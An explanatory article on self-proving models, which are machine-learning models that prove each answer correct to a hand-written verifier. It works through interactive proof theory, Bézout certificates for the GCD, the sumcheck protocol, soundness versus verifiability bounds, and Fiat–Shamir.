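# Self-proving models: training a model to prove that each of its answers is correct

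## Trusting one answer, and proofs from someone you do not trust

A self-proving model is a machine-learning model that answers a question and then proves to a separate program, called the verifier, that this particular answer is correct. The verifier is ordinary code that people have written and analysed by hand. It queries the model and accepts or rejects the answer based on the replies. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defined such models and proposed two ways of training them. The paper combines machine learning, which fits programs to examples, with the theory of interactive proofs, the study of how a weak computer can check the claims of a much stronger, untrusted one.

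An everyday problem motivates self-proving models. Bob is studying for an algebra exam and asks a large language model a question. The model, a program that has learned to generate text from a great deal of existing text, outputs 42. Bob knows that it scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he has to decide whether to believe this particular answer.

The score is a statement about an average. Write F* for the ground truth, the function that fixes the correct output for each input, and μ for the input distribution, the source from which the test questions come. Amit and colleagues call a model α-correct if

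Pr[y = F*(x)] ≥ α,

where x is a random input from μ and y is the model's answer to it. A model with α = 0.99 may get 100 of every 10,000 questions wrong (a simple multiplication), and nothing in the score marks which ones. Nor do the errors have to fall evenly. If one kind of question makes up 1% of μ, a model can fail on every question of that kind and still reach 99%, and a user who asks only such questions will get only wrong answers. In a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, sets this average-case trust against worst-case trust, which has to hold for the one input and output that the user actually has.

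Bob can't rely on the model's explanation of its answer, because language models sometimes explain wrong answers persuasively and sometimes fail to defend right ones. He needs a kind of argument that nobody can make for a wrong answer, and a way to check it that takes less work than solving the problem.

### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists had a theory of such arguments long before language models existed. In the simplest case, a prover writes down a string, and a verifier checks in a reasonable time that it establishes the claim. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) extended this by letting the two parties exchange messages and flip coins. The prover has unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.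 This is the usual formal definition of "efficient". Because of the coin flips, the verifier has a very small chance of error.

One of their examples shows how questions and coins can expose a false claim. A number y is a quadratic residue modulo x if some square leaves the same remainder as y on division by x. Suppose the prover claims that y is *not* a residue. The verifier picks a random number z and flips a coin, keeping both secret. It sends the remainder of z² on heads and of z²·y on tails, and the prover has to say which way the coin fell. For example, when x = 7, the squares leave remainders 1, 2 and 4. If y = 3, which is not a residue, multiplying those by y gives 3, 6 and 5, so the two kinds of message never overlap and a powerful prover always answers correctly. If y = 2, which is a residue, multiplying gives 2, 4 and 1, so heads and tails produce the same messages equally often,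 and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore answers correctly on all of n coin flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in a million when n = 20.

The verifier in this protocol "needs not to trust (or know the program of) the machine" that acts as the prover, as Goldwasser and colleagues put it. It only has to trust its own random coin flips. This makes the theory attractive for machine learning, where the prover is a large trained model whose inner workings few people claim to understand.

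Amit and colleagues adapt the definition to model outputs. The claim being checked is always "y is the correct output for x", and ⟨V, P⟩(x, y) denotes the decision that verifier V reaches after questioning prover P about this claim. A verifier for F* must satisfy two conditions.

Completeness means that every correct answer has a proof. There is some prover P*, the honest prover, such that for every input x

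Pr[⟨V, P*⟩(x, F*(x)) accepts] = 1.

Soundness means that a wrong answer almost never gets through, whoever argues for it. For every prover P, every input x and every y ≠ F*(x),

Pr[⟨V, P⟩(x, y) accepts] ≤ s.

The number s is the soundness error. (The 1989 definition also tolerates a small failure rate on true claims; this one does not.)

Completeness requires only that one good prover exist, while soundness must hold against every prover, including those with unbounded computing power that know the verifier's code. Soundness also covers every input, regardless of the distribution μ, so a question unlike the training data gets the same protection as a routine one. The verifier's designer has to establish s by a mathematical argument about the verifier's specification, because testing a sample of provers can't rule out another that is better at fooling the verifier.

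The bound s limits the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, not the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If a prover offers only wrong answers, every answer the verifier accepts from it is wrong, though a small s makes such acceptances rare. A rejection can mean that the answer was wrong, or that it was right but the prover argued badly. Amit and colleagues advise a user who sees a rejection to generate another answer or find a better model. Each new attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, so over k attempts the probability of being fooled can rise to about k·s, the sum of the separate chances. It is easy to reduce s. If the verifier runs the whole protocol m times with fresh randomness and accepts only when every run accepts, the error falls from s to at most sᵐ, and the honest prover still always succeeds.

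Amit and colleagues also require the verifier to be more efficient than the honest prover. Without this requirement, a verifier could ignore the prover, compute F*(x) for itself and compare the result with y. That verifier would be complete, and sound with s = 0, but useless, because anyone able to run it would not need the model. They measure efficiency by polynomial running time, as is customary in the field, and note that memory or circuit depth would also work. Efficiency also bears on trust. They describe the verifier as an efficient and simple algorithm that runs in a trustworthy environment, and a short program is much easier to get right, and to inspect, than whatever produced the answer.

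### A proof system for the greatest common divisor

The proof system that Amit and colleagues use in their experiments is far simpler than the coin-flipping protocol. It concerns the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers x0 and x1, the largest number that divides both. The prover sends a claimed answer y together with two integers z0 and z1, either of which may be negative. The verifier accepts if and only if

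- y divides both x0 and x1, and
- y = z0·x0 + z1·x1.

Integers that pass this test are called Bézout coefficients. The test works because any number that divides both x0 and x1 also divides z0·x0 + z1·x1, which equals y. The GCD therefore divides y, so y is at least as large as the GCD. But y also passed the first check, so it is a common divisor of x0 and x1 and cannot be larger than the GCD, which means the two are equal.

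Amit and colleagues use 212 and 159 as their illustration. A prover that claims the greatest common divisor is 53 can send the coefficients (1, −1). The verifier accepts after checking that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4·53 and 159 = 3·53) and that 1·212 − 1·159 = 53. If the prover claims 51 instead, the first check fails whatever coefficients it sends, because dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8.

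If the prover claims that the answer is 1, a case the paper's example does not include, the first check passes because 1 divides every integer. To pass the second check, the prover needs integers z0 and z1 with z0·212 + z1·159 = 1. The left-hand side equals 53·(4·z0 + 3·z1), which is always a multiple of 53, and 1 is not. No such integers exist, so no amount of computing power would help the prover. The verifier needs this equation to reject answers that are too small, and it needs the divisibility check to reject answers that are too large. For example, 106 passes the second check because 2·212 − 2·159 = 106, but it fails the first because it does not divide 159.

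The soundness error here is zero. The verifier uses no randomness and needs no queries, though it can send a dummy query to fit the general definition. It reads one message and checks the arithmetic. Completeness holds because the honest prover runs the extended Euclidean algorithm, which always produces the GCD along with suitable coefficients. The verifier also accepts other coefficients that give the claimed answer. For example, (4, −5) proves the claim 53 just as well as (1, −1), since 848 − 795 = 53.

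Checking takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions with remainder, however many steps the Euclidean algorithm would take. For 212 and 159, checking is no less work, because the algorithm finishes after two divisions. For 46 and 39 the algorithm needs five, and the number tends to grow with the length of the inputs. The GCD is easy to compute without a language model, but it is a useful test case because the honest prover, the verifier and the proof of soundness all fit on a page.

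### Checking results before machine learning

The idea of checking each output instead of trusting the program that produced it is much older than self-proving models. Manuel Blum proposed "program checkers" in 1988, and *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) gave the standard account. A checker is an efficient, usually randomised program that runs each time the main program runs and accepts or rejects that result with high confidence. Blum's own efficiency requirement was that the checker's running time must grow strictly more slowly than that of the program it checks.

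A second line of work came out of a bug in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. In 1991 its developers added a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. The method was well known and had a correct proof, but two years later a researcher sent in a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. The bug took days to find. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) tell this story in *Certifying Algorithms* to explain why the LEDA developers decided that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check. They call such a program a certifying algorithm. With each output it returns a witness, which is evidence that the output is correct. The repaired planarity test returns an embedding of the graph in the plane when the answer is "yes" and a subgraph that no planar graph can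 contain when the answer is "no". McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and the extended Euclidean algorithm is among their first examples.

They also observe that a user needs to understand why a witness proves the answer correct, but not why a witness always exists. In proof-system terms, the user needs to understand only soundness and can leave completeness to the experts. This helps a lot with planarity, because the user needs only a short counting argument to see that a graph containing one of the forbidden subgraphs cannot be planar, and can skip the proof of the famous theorem that every non-planar graph contains one.

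Compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can execute, show most clearly how much work this saves. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, by Namjoshi and Zuck, compares two efforts on the same kind of compiler step, about 1,000 lines of code. Proving the step correct for every input took roughly 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. Making the step issue a checkable certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The certificates give a weaker guarantee, since they cover only the runs that actually happen, but those are the runs a user cares about. The approach is still in use. Oertel's doctoral thesis at Lund University, *Certifying Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), applies it to the general-purpose solvers that handle planning, scheduling and hardware verification.

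Namjoshi and Zuck stress that a certificate depends only on the specification, the precise statement of what counts as a correct answer, and not on the program that produced it. One verified checker for sorted lists therefore works for every sorting program, including those not yet written. This matters for neural networks because the same checker also works for a program produced by training. The method doesn't work without an exact specification, and Namjoshi and Zuck list machine-learning models for imprecisely specified tasks among the open problems.

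A learned prover does not come with a guarantee of completeness. The designer of a certifying algorithm writes the step that constructs the witness and can prove that, barring bugs, it works on every input. A trained model has only learned from examples how to produce answers and witnesses, and it will fail on some inputs, either because the answer is wrong or because the answer is right but the proof is invalid. Coming close to the honest prover does not necessarily help, since, as Amit and colleagues point out, classical proof systems do not guarantee that an "almost honest" prover can convince the verifier. A single wrong digit in a Bézout coefficient is enough for rejection. Soundness is unaffected because it never depended on the prover, but the model's ability to prove its answers can be stated only as a frequency over inputs from μ.

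## What makes a model self-proving

Amit and colleagues define a self-proving model by how often it gets its answers accepted.

1. The user gives the model an input x, and the model generates an answer y.
2. The verifier, which has both x and y, computes a query q1 and sends it to the model.
3. The model generates a reply a1. Its prompt is everything so far: x, y and q1.
4. The two repeat this for R rounds, a number that the proof system fixes in advance. Each new query can depend on the earlier replies and on fresh coin flips.
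5. The verifier runs a final check on x, y and all the queries and replies, and outputs "accept" or "reject".

The transcript is the record of the interaction, (y, q1, a1, …, qR, aR). The verifier uses only what the model sends back, not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the model can run on someone else's computer.

The proof system for the greatest common divisor (GCD) is the shortest case, with one round and no real query. In an example from Paradise, the inputs are 92 and 78. The model answers 2 and sends the coefficients −11 and 13. The verifier accepts after checking that 2 divides both inputs and that −11·92 + 13·78 = 2.

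A self-proving model both answers questions and proves that its answers are correct. Completeness guarantees that an honest prover exists but doesn't provide one, so someone who had trained a model only to answer would still have to find a prover for its answers. Paradise's solution is to learn answering and proving together.

### Verifiability

The verifiability of a model P, with respect to a verifier V and an input distribution μ, is

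ver(P) = Pr[⟨V, P⟩(x, y) accepts],

where x is a random input from μ and y is the answer that P generates for it. The probability also covers the verifier's coin flips and any randomness in the model's replies. Amit and colleagues call P β-self-proving with respect to V and μ if ver(P) ≥ β.

A model's verifiability depends on the verifier. A model that has learned to send Bézout coefficients may have a verifiability of 0.96 with the GCD verifier and zero with a verifier that checks a different kind of proof. The paper's training methods require a separate model for each kind of question. Paradise lists as an open problem whether a single model could prove its answers to every verifier in some class.

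People design the verifier before training starts, and training never changes it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), which trains both provers and verifiers, points out that self-proving models depend on hand-crafted verifiers. This restricts self-proving models to questions for which someone can write a verifier, but it also lets the designer prove a bound on the soundness error s.

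A model with β = 0.96 might prove its answer every time on 96% of inputs and never on the rest, or it might succeed 96% of the time on each input. The definition does not distinguish between these cases, but trying again after a rejection helps only in the second.

### Two separate guarantees

A user of a self-proving model relies on soundness and on verifiability, which have little in common.

| | Soundness | Verifiability |
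|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | the verifier | the model |
| Inputs covered | every input | an average over μ |
| Provers covered | every prover | this model only |
| How to establish it | a mathematical proof | tests on sampled inputs |
| After retraining the model | still holds | needs a new measurement |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly sorts earlier work by whether the guarantees limit false acceptance for every prover strategy or limit only the average error over a distribution of tasks.

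Consider again a model that fails on one kind of question, which makes up 1% of μ. Its average correctness and average verifiability both look excellent. But a user who asks only such questions gets wrong answers every time. If the model is ordinary, these look like any other answers, whereas if it is self-proving, the verifier rejects them. The self-proving model is no more capable, but its failures are visible. Amit and colleagues write in their abstract that "all incorrect outputs (of any model) are detected by V", which is slightly too strong. It is exactly true when s = 0, as it is for the GCD. Otherwise the verifier catches each wrong answer with probability at least 1 − s.

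Neither guarantee is much use without the other. A sound verifier that no available model can satisfy rejects everything. A verifier that accepts everything gives every model a verifiability of 1, so without a proven s, β is only an acceptance rate. Paradise remarks that the verifiers in the later systems that train models on a verifier's decisions "have rarely been provably sound".

### From verifiability to correctness

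With a sound verifier, high verifiability implies high correctness. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

Pr[accepted] = Pr[correct and accepted] + Pr[wrong and accepted] ≤ Pr[correct] + Pr[wrong and accepted].

For a β-self-proving model the left-hand side is at least β. The last term is at most s, because on every input a wrong answer passes with probability at most s. Therefore

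Pr[correct] ≥ β − s.

Paradise sets this as an exercise for his students, stated in terms of failure rates. If the model fails to convince the verifier with probability at most ε and the soundness error is δ, then the model is correct with probability at least 1 − δ − ε.

If β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, the model is correct on at least 95% of inputs from μ. The paper does not calculate how many wrong answers remain if a user keeps only the accepted ones, but these values give a bound. On average, out of 10,000 questions, the verifier accepts at least 9,600 answers, and at most 500 answers are wrong. The verifier accepts at most 1% of those 500, so at most 5 accepted answers are wrong. Soundness alone does not give this bound. The bound is also an average over μ, and it no longer applies if the questions come from a different distribution.

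A tester can use the bound without an answer key. To estimate verifiability, the tester draws inputs from μ, runs the model against the verifier and records the fraction of runs the verifier accepts. Subtracting s from that fraction gives an estimated lower bound on correctness, even for problems the tester could not solve.

Repeating the protocol makes s smaller, but it can also reduce β, because a trained model, unlike the honest prover, may fail some runs. If the model passes each run independently with probability 0.96, it passes ten in a row with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.66. The verifier then rejects about a third of the answers, and the correctness that the bound guarantees drops from 0.95 to 0.66, even though the answers are the same. Repetition does not reduce β if the model's failures all come from inputs that it can never handle.

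A model that is always right can still have zero verifiability. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that gave the right GCD on 99.8% of test inputs. It had learned to output only the answer, so it had no coefficients to send and could not prove any of its answers.

### Why the verifier has to ask the questions itself

A language model trained on many transcripts could write a complete new one, including the verifier's queries. If the protocol uses random queries, such a transcript doesn't prove that the answer is correct, because the model wrote the queries itself.

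The protocol for quadratic residues shows why. Suppose a model falsely claims that 2 is not a residue modulo 7. If a live verifier sends the query 2, it may have flipped heads and squared 3 (9 leaves remainder 2) or flipped tails and doubled 1², and the model can only guess which. A model that writes both sides does not have to guess. It chooses heads and z = 3, writes the query 2, and replies "heads". It can write twenty such rounds with every reply correct, even though a live verifier would almost always reject the false claim within twenty rounds.

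The proof of soundness assumes that the prover does not know the queries in advance, as Amit and colleagues note in their appendix. In practice, the program that runs the interaction has to stop the model after each reply and insert a query that the verifier has just computed. The verifier does not always have to keep its coin flips secret. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, distinguishes private-coin protocols such as the one above, where the verifier hides its flips, from public-coin protocols, where it reveals them. In a public-coin protocol, the prover sees each flip only after committing to its previous message, so a transcript that the model wrote alone is worthless there too.

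A one-message proof is different because there are no queries to invent. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking such a proof to reading a proof in a book, with no chance to ask the author anything. In the GCD proof, for example, the model can attach its two coefficients to the answer, and anyone can check them immediately or years later. The verifier may still flip coins, as long as it does so after the proof has arrived. By contrast, a stored transcript of a longer interaction convinces only someone who trusts that a real verifier chose the queries at the time.

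The Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) mentions, is a partial way around this. It replaces the verifier's random queries in a public-coin protocol with the output of a cryptographic hash function applied to the claim and the messages so far. The hash function is fixed but scrambles its input unpredictably, so the prover can work out the queries alone and send everything at once, but can't choose them directly. With enough computing power, however, it can keep altering its messages until the hash function produces convenient queries. Soundness therefore depends on the assumption that the prover's computing power is limited. *State of the Art Report* calls systems with this weaker kind of soundness argument systems. They don't meet the definition that Amit and colleagues use, which requires soundness against every prover.

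### Approximate answers and questions with several answers

So far each input has had exactly one correct output, and any other output has counted as wrong. Amit and colleagues relax this with a loss function ℓ(x, y), which measures how bad the answer y is for the input x on a scale from 0 to 1, and a threshold λ for how much loss the user will tolerate. The two conditions on the verifier become:

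- Completeness: if ℓ(x, y) = 0, the honest prover gets y accepted with probability 1.
- Soundness: if ℓ(x, y) > λ, no prover gets y accepted with probability greater than s.

Counting prime numbers is a simple example of a task where an approximate answer may be good enough. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Let the loss be the relative error, capped at 1, and let λ = 0.05. The honest prover must be able to prove 168, and the verifier must almost always reject 180, which is off by about 7%. The verifier may accept or reject 170, which is off by about 1%, so the designer doesn't have to build a verifier that can tell a perfect answer from a nearly perfect one.

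The definition of verifiability is unchanged, and the same derivation now gives Pr[ℓ(x, y) ≤ λ] ≥ β − s. A user learns that an accepted answer is probably close enough, but not that it is exact. Setting the loss to 0 for the right answer and 1 for all others recovers the original definition.

The loss determines what "close" means. One option that Amit and colleagues discuss is the fraction of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, that someone would have to change to make the answer correct. With λ = 0.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens could contain up to ten wrong ones. This measure suits a long table of independent values but not a computer program, where one wrong token can ruin the result. Theorists had already studied proof systems with this loss, called "interactive proofs of proximity", to build verifiers that run in less time than it takes to read the whole input. Amit and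 colleagues use the idea to bring proof systems closer to what people usually want from machine learning.

The same approach covers questions with several correct answers. The ground truth is then a relation instead of a function F*. The relation is the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable output for x, and the loss is 0 exactly for those pairs. For example, if the task is to find a divisor of x other than 1 and x itself, 7 and 13 are both correct for 91, while 97 has no correct output because it is prime.

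Inputs without a correct answer limit verifiability. If 10% of the inputs drawn from μ are prime, a verifier with s = 0 can accept at most 90% of even a perfect model's answers. The designer can remove this limit by adding "there is none" to the acceptable outputs for primes, but the verifier must then check proofs that a number is prime, which requires a different proof system from checking a division.

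### Versions of the paper

The first preprint of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* is dated 24 May 2024. Two days later, Amit and colleagues also posted it to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a repository for theoretical computer science. A revision on 7 June corrected the statement of one theorem and a small error in its proof. It also added the remark containing the β − s bound, and a table comparing the worst-case and average-case guarantees.

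That summer, Amit and colleagues presented the paper at workshops at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They gave contributed talks at two workshops, one on the theory of foundation models and the other on algorithmic decision-making and society, and presented a poster at a third, on human feedback for AI alignment. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists four workshop entries for the paper.

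The version in the main track of NeurIPS, another leading conference, has a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract describes two training methods, Transcript Learning and Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, instead of the one generic method in the 2024 abstracts, and it leaves out the GCD experiment they included. The proceedings page does not include the referees' reports, so it doesn't show what they objected to.

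## Which questions a verifier can check, and at what cost

Amit and colleagues' definition applies to every question that has a verifier. They leave the problem of identifying those questions to the literature on proof systems. They measure the resources an interactive proof needs by the number of rounds, the total length of the messages, and the work done by the honest prover and by the verifier. All four tend to grow as F* gets harder to compute.

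### Answers with short certificates

The easiest answers to check come with a short certificate, a string that the verifier can check alone in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the example of a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With 20 points there are 19!/2 round trips, or about 6·10¹⁶, and a naive search might have to try them all. To check a proposed trip, the verifier only has to confirm that it lists each point once and that the network contains the 20 links it uses. The Bézout coefficients in the GCD proof are also a certificate of this kind.

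NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. No known type of certificate is short for every network *without* a Hamiltonian cycle. A self-proving model has to prove correct "no" answers too, because completeness covers every correct answer. Scheduling has the same difficulty. A model that answers "the minimum is 12 nurses" has to prove that 12 can cover the ward and that 11 can't, but a rota for 12 proves only the first.

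### What interaction adds

A verifier can check far more if it can interact with the prover and use randomness. In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, proved the results behind the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes.

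PSPACE contains a very wide range of problems because a computer can reuse memory. A program can check all 6·10¹⁶ round trips while storing only the current one, so the problem of showing that a network has no Hamiltonian cycle is in PSPACE and therefore has an interactive proof. The same is true of deciding which player can force a win in a board game, as long as the number of moves grows only polynomially with the size of the board.

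The theorem also limits which questions a verifier can check. Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22* explain that a program can use polynomial memory to work out the best prover's chance of success by going through the tree of possible conversations with the verifier. Interaction therefore can't help with a problem outside PSPACE, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

IP = PSPACE limits only the verifier's work, so it does not settle what is practical. According to *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016), the proof system behind the theorem needs a polynomial number of rounds and a prover that runs for exponential time. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the honest provers in these early protocols take more than polynomial time even when the problem is easy to solve. A model could therefore find the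 right answer quickly but have no feasible way of proving it.

### The sumcheck protocol

The main tool behind these results is the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check the value of a sum that would take it too long to compute. The sum adds up the values of a polynomial g in m variables over all 2ᵐ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1.

Many logical questions can be written as sums of this kind. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "A and B" becomes A·B, "not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A or B" becomes A + B − A·B. The formula "x1 or x2" then becomes x1 + x2 − x1·x2, which equals 1 for the three assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 for the fourth, so the sum over all four is 3, the number of satisfying assignments. A prover that shows such a sum is 0 has proved that no assignment satisfies the formula, a kind of "no" answer with no known short certificate. A prover can also show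 that two formulas are equivalent by showing that the number of assignments on which they disagree is 0.

As a small example, take

g(x1, x2) = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x1 + 1,

with all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder on division by 101 counts. The values of g at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the sum is 11. An honest prover and the verifier proceed as follows.

1. The prover claims 11 and sends the polynomial 7X + 2. To find it, the prover leaves the first variable open as X and adds the two cases x2 = 0 and x2 = 1, which gives (2X + 1) + (5X + 1).
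2. The verifier checks that the values of 7X + 2 at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claim: 2 + 9 = 11. It then picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 5, and computes 7·5 + 2 = 37. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
3. The prover sends g(5, X), which is 15X + 11.
4. The verifier checks that 11 + 26 = 37. It picks a second random number, say 7, and computes 15·7 + 11 = 116, which leaves remainder 15.
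5. The verifier computes g(5, 7) for itself. This is 105 + 10 + 1 = 116, again with remainder 15, so it accepts.

The verifier evaluated g only once. That saves little when the sum has four terms, but with m variables the verifier needs m rounds and one evaluation of g instead of 2ᵐ evaluations.

Suppose a prover claims 12. It can't send 7X + 2, because 2 + 9 is not 12. It has to send another line, such as 8X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 10. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, which happens with probability 1/101, both lines give 2, so the remaining claim is true and the prover can finish honestly.

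If the verifier picks 5 instead, the false line gives 42, while the true value is 37. To defend 42, the prover must again replace the true line, 15X + 11, with a false one such as 20X + 11. The two lines also meet at a single point, so the prover has one more chance in 101 of going undetected. If the verifier then picks 7, the false line gives 151, or 50 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 15 and rejects.

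The prover therefore passes with probability at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2%. Unlimited computing power does not improve its chances, because it must send each line before it receives the random number. A prover that received the 5 in advance could send 63X + 25. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 12 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 37, the true value, so the rest of the proof would pass.

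Goldwasser and colleagues include a proof that if g has m variables and degree at most d in each, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a false claim survives with probability at most m·d/p. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d points, so in each of the m rounds, at most d of the verifier's p possible random choices can hide a false claim. The prime also has to be larger than any value the sum could take. Otherwise a false claim could leave the same remainder as the true sum, as 112 and 11 do modulo 101.

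In this protocol, the honest prover can have far more work to do than the verifier. For a polynomial g in 100 variables, the verifier needs only 100 short rounds, but the prover's first message depends on all 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Adding them up at a billion billion terms per second would take about 40,000 years. A prover can avoid this only if g has structure that allows a shortcut.

### Making the error smaller

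An error of 2% is too high for most purposes. The simplest remedy is to run the protocol n times and accept only if every run accepts, which reduces a soundness error of s to at most sⁿ. This bound holds even if the prover learns from earlier runs, because soundness applies to *every* prover, so each run accepts a false claim with probability at most s whatever happened before. Five runs of the example reduce the error from 2/101 to about 3 in a billion.

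In sumcheck, using a larger prime reduces the error with less work than repetition. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a single run of the two-variable protocol has an error of about 10⁻¹⁸. Reaching that error modulo 101 would take eleven runs. Repetition works for every protocol, though, including those without such a parameter, and the runs can take place in parallel without adding rounds.

Repetition can also lower a trained model's verifiability, as the previous section explained. The standard solution is for the verifier to count how many runs accept, rather than require all of them to. Goldwasser and colleagues' general definition of interactive proofs allows an honest prover that succeeds only two-thirds of the time and a soundness error of one-third, and repeating the protocol in this way reduces both kinds of error. Suppose a model passes each run independently with probability 0.96, s = 0.01,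 and the verifier accepts an answer that passes at least eight runs out of ten. The verifier then accepts the model's correct answers about 99.4% of the time, instead of 66% when all ten runs must pass, and a wrong answer passes with probability below 10⁻¹⁴.

### Proofs that an ordinary computer can produce

In 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues published the first version of their work on doubly efficient proof systems, in which the honest prover, like the verifier, runs in polynomial time. The full title includes the phrase "Interactive Proofs for Muggles" because the literature had traditionally named the all-powerful prover Merlin, and Muggles are the people without magical powers in the Harry Potter books.

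Delegated computing motivated Goldwasser and colleagues. Projects such as SETI@home send pieces of a large computation to volunteers, any of whom could return a made-up result. The organisers want each result to come with a proof that they can check much faster than they could redo the work. A polynomial-time limit on the verifier is too weak, because the verifier would have enough time to do the whole computation without the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore want the verifier to run in close to the time it takes to read the input.

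Their theorem describes a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two values. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of layers between input and output. For example, a circuit that adds up 2²⁰ numbers needs about a million gates but only 20 layers, because each layer adds the remaining numbers in pairs, halving their number. For a circuit of size S and depth d on an input of length n, the prover's running time is polynomial in S, and the verifier's is n times a polynomial in d and log S. Correct results always pass. A wrong result passes a single run with probability at most 1/2, and repeating the run lowers that probability.

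The protocol works backwards from the output.

1. The prover states the output of the circuit.
2. Both parties treat the values in each layer as points on a polynomial of low degree. Changing a single gate's value changes this polynomial almost everywhere, so an error can't hide in one place.
3. Any value of one layer's polynomial is a weighted sum over gates in the layer before it. The prover and verifier run sumcheck on this sum, which replaces a claim about one layer with a claim about two values in the layer before. A further short exchange reduces the two values to one.
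4. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input, where the verifier computes the required value itself.

The verifier never goes through the whole circuit, so it needs another way to determine how the gates connect. The theorem requires circuits with a structure regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can compute the facts it needs about the wiring before it receives any input, because they depend only on its own coin flips. This preparation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

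The verifier saves the most work on computations that split well into parallel steps. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices by the school method takes 10¹² multiplications, while the input consists of 2·10⁸ numbers. The verifier's work is close to the size of the input, though the extra factor increases it somewhat. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler later built the first working system based on this protocol.

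A computation with many steps that must happen one after another gives a deep circuit, so the verifier saves little or no time. A theorem by Reingold and colleagues covers many of these cases. It applies to computations that run in polynomial time and use limited memory, which Amit and colleagues summarise as less than proportional to the length of the input. An example would be a simulation that updates a small table millions of times. The honest prover again runs in polynomial time, the verifier's time is almost proportional to the length of the input, and the number of rounds stays constant as the input grows.

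| Proof system | Questions covered | Honest prover | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP certificate | "yes" answers with a short certificate | may need an infeasible search | one message |
| IP = PSPACE | anything solvable in polynomial memory | exponential time | polynomially many |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | computations with shallow, regular circuits | polynomial time | grows with the depth |
| Reingold and colleagues | polynomial time and limited memory | polynomial time | constant |

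It is often worth looking for a certificate that suits the particular problem before turning to a protocol that covers a whole class of problems. For example, nobody knows whether shallow circuits can compute the GCD of two long numbers, but a prover can show that a claimed GCD is correct by sending two Bézout coefficients in a single message.

Neither doubly-efficient theorem covers every polynomial-time computation. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Kalai, Raz and Rothblum later found a two-message scheme that does, but its soundness depends on cryptographic assumptions and holds only against provers with limited computing power.

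### Attaching the proof to the answer

The same weakening of soundness allows a non-interactive proof. Sumcheck is a public-coin protocol, so the Fiat–Shamir heuristic can replace the verifier's random numbers with hash outputs, and the prover can write the whole exchange to a file that anyone can check later.

In the sumcheck example, the prover would hash the polynomial g, the claim 11 and its first message, 7X + 2, and use the output modulo 101 in place of the verifier's first random number. It would then hash everything so far together with its second message to get the second number. The proof consists of the two messages. A reader recomputes the hashes and makes the same checks as the live verifier. If the prover were a self-proving model, the program running it could compute each hash and insert it as the next query.

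With a prime as small as 101, a cheating prover can easily retry in private until the hash function produces a number that lets a false claim pass. To prove the false claim 12, it can choose from 100 first lines that each meet the true line at one point. Each hash lands on that point with probability of about 1/101, so the prover needs about a hundred attempts on average, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

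A larger prime makes this search impractical. With a prime near 2¹²⁸, it would take about 3·10³⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ attempts per second. Soundness still holds only against provers with bounded computing power, which may be acceptable for a trained model on real hardware. The soundness error depends on how much computing the prover, or whoever runs it, can do.

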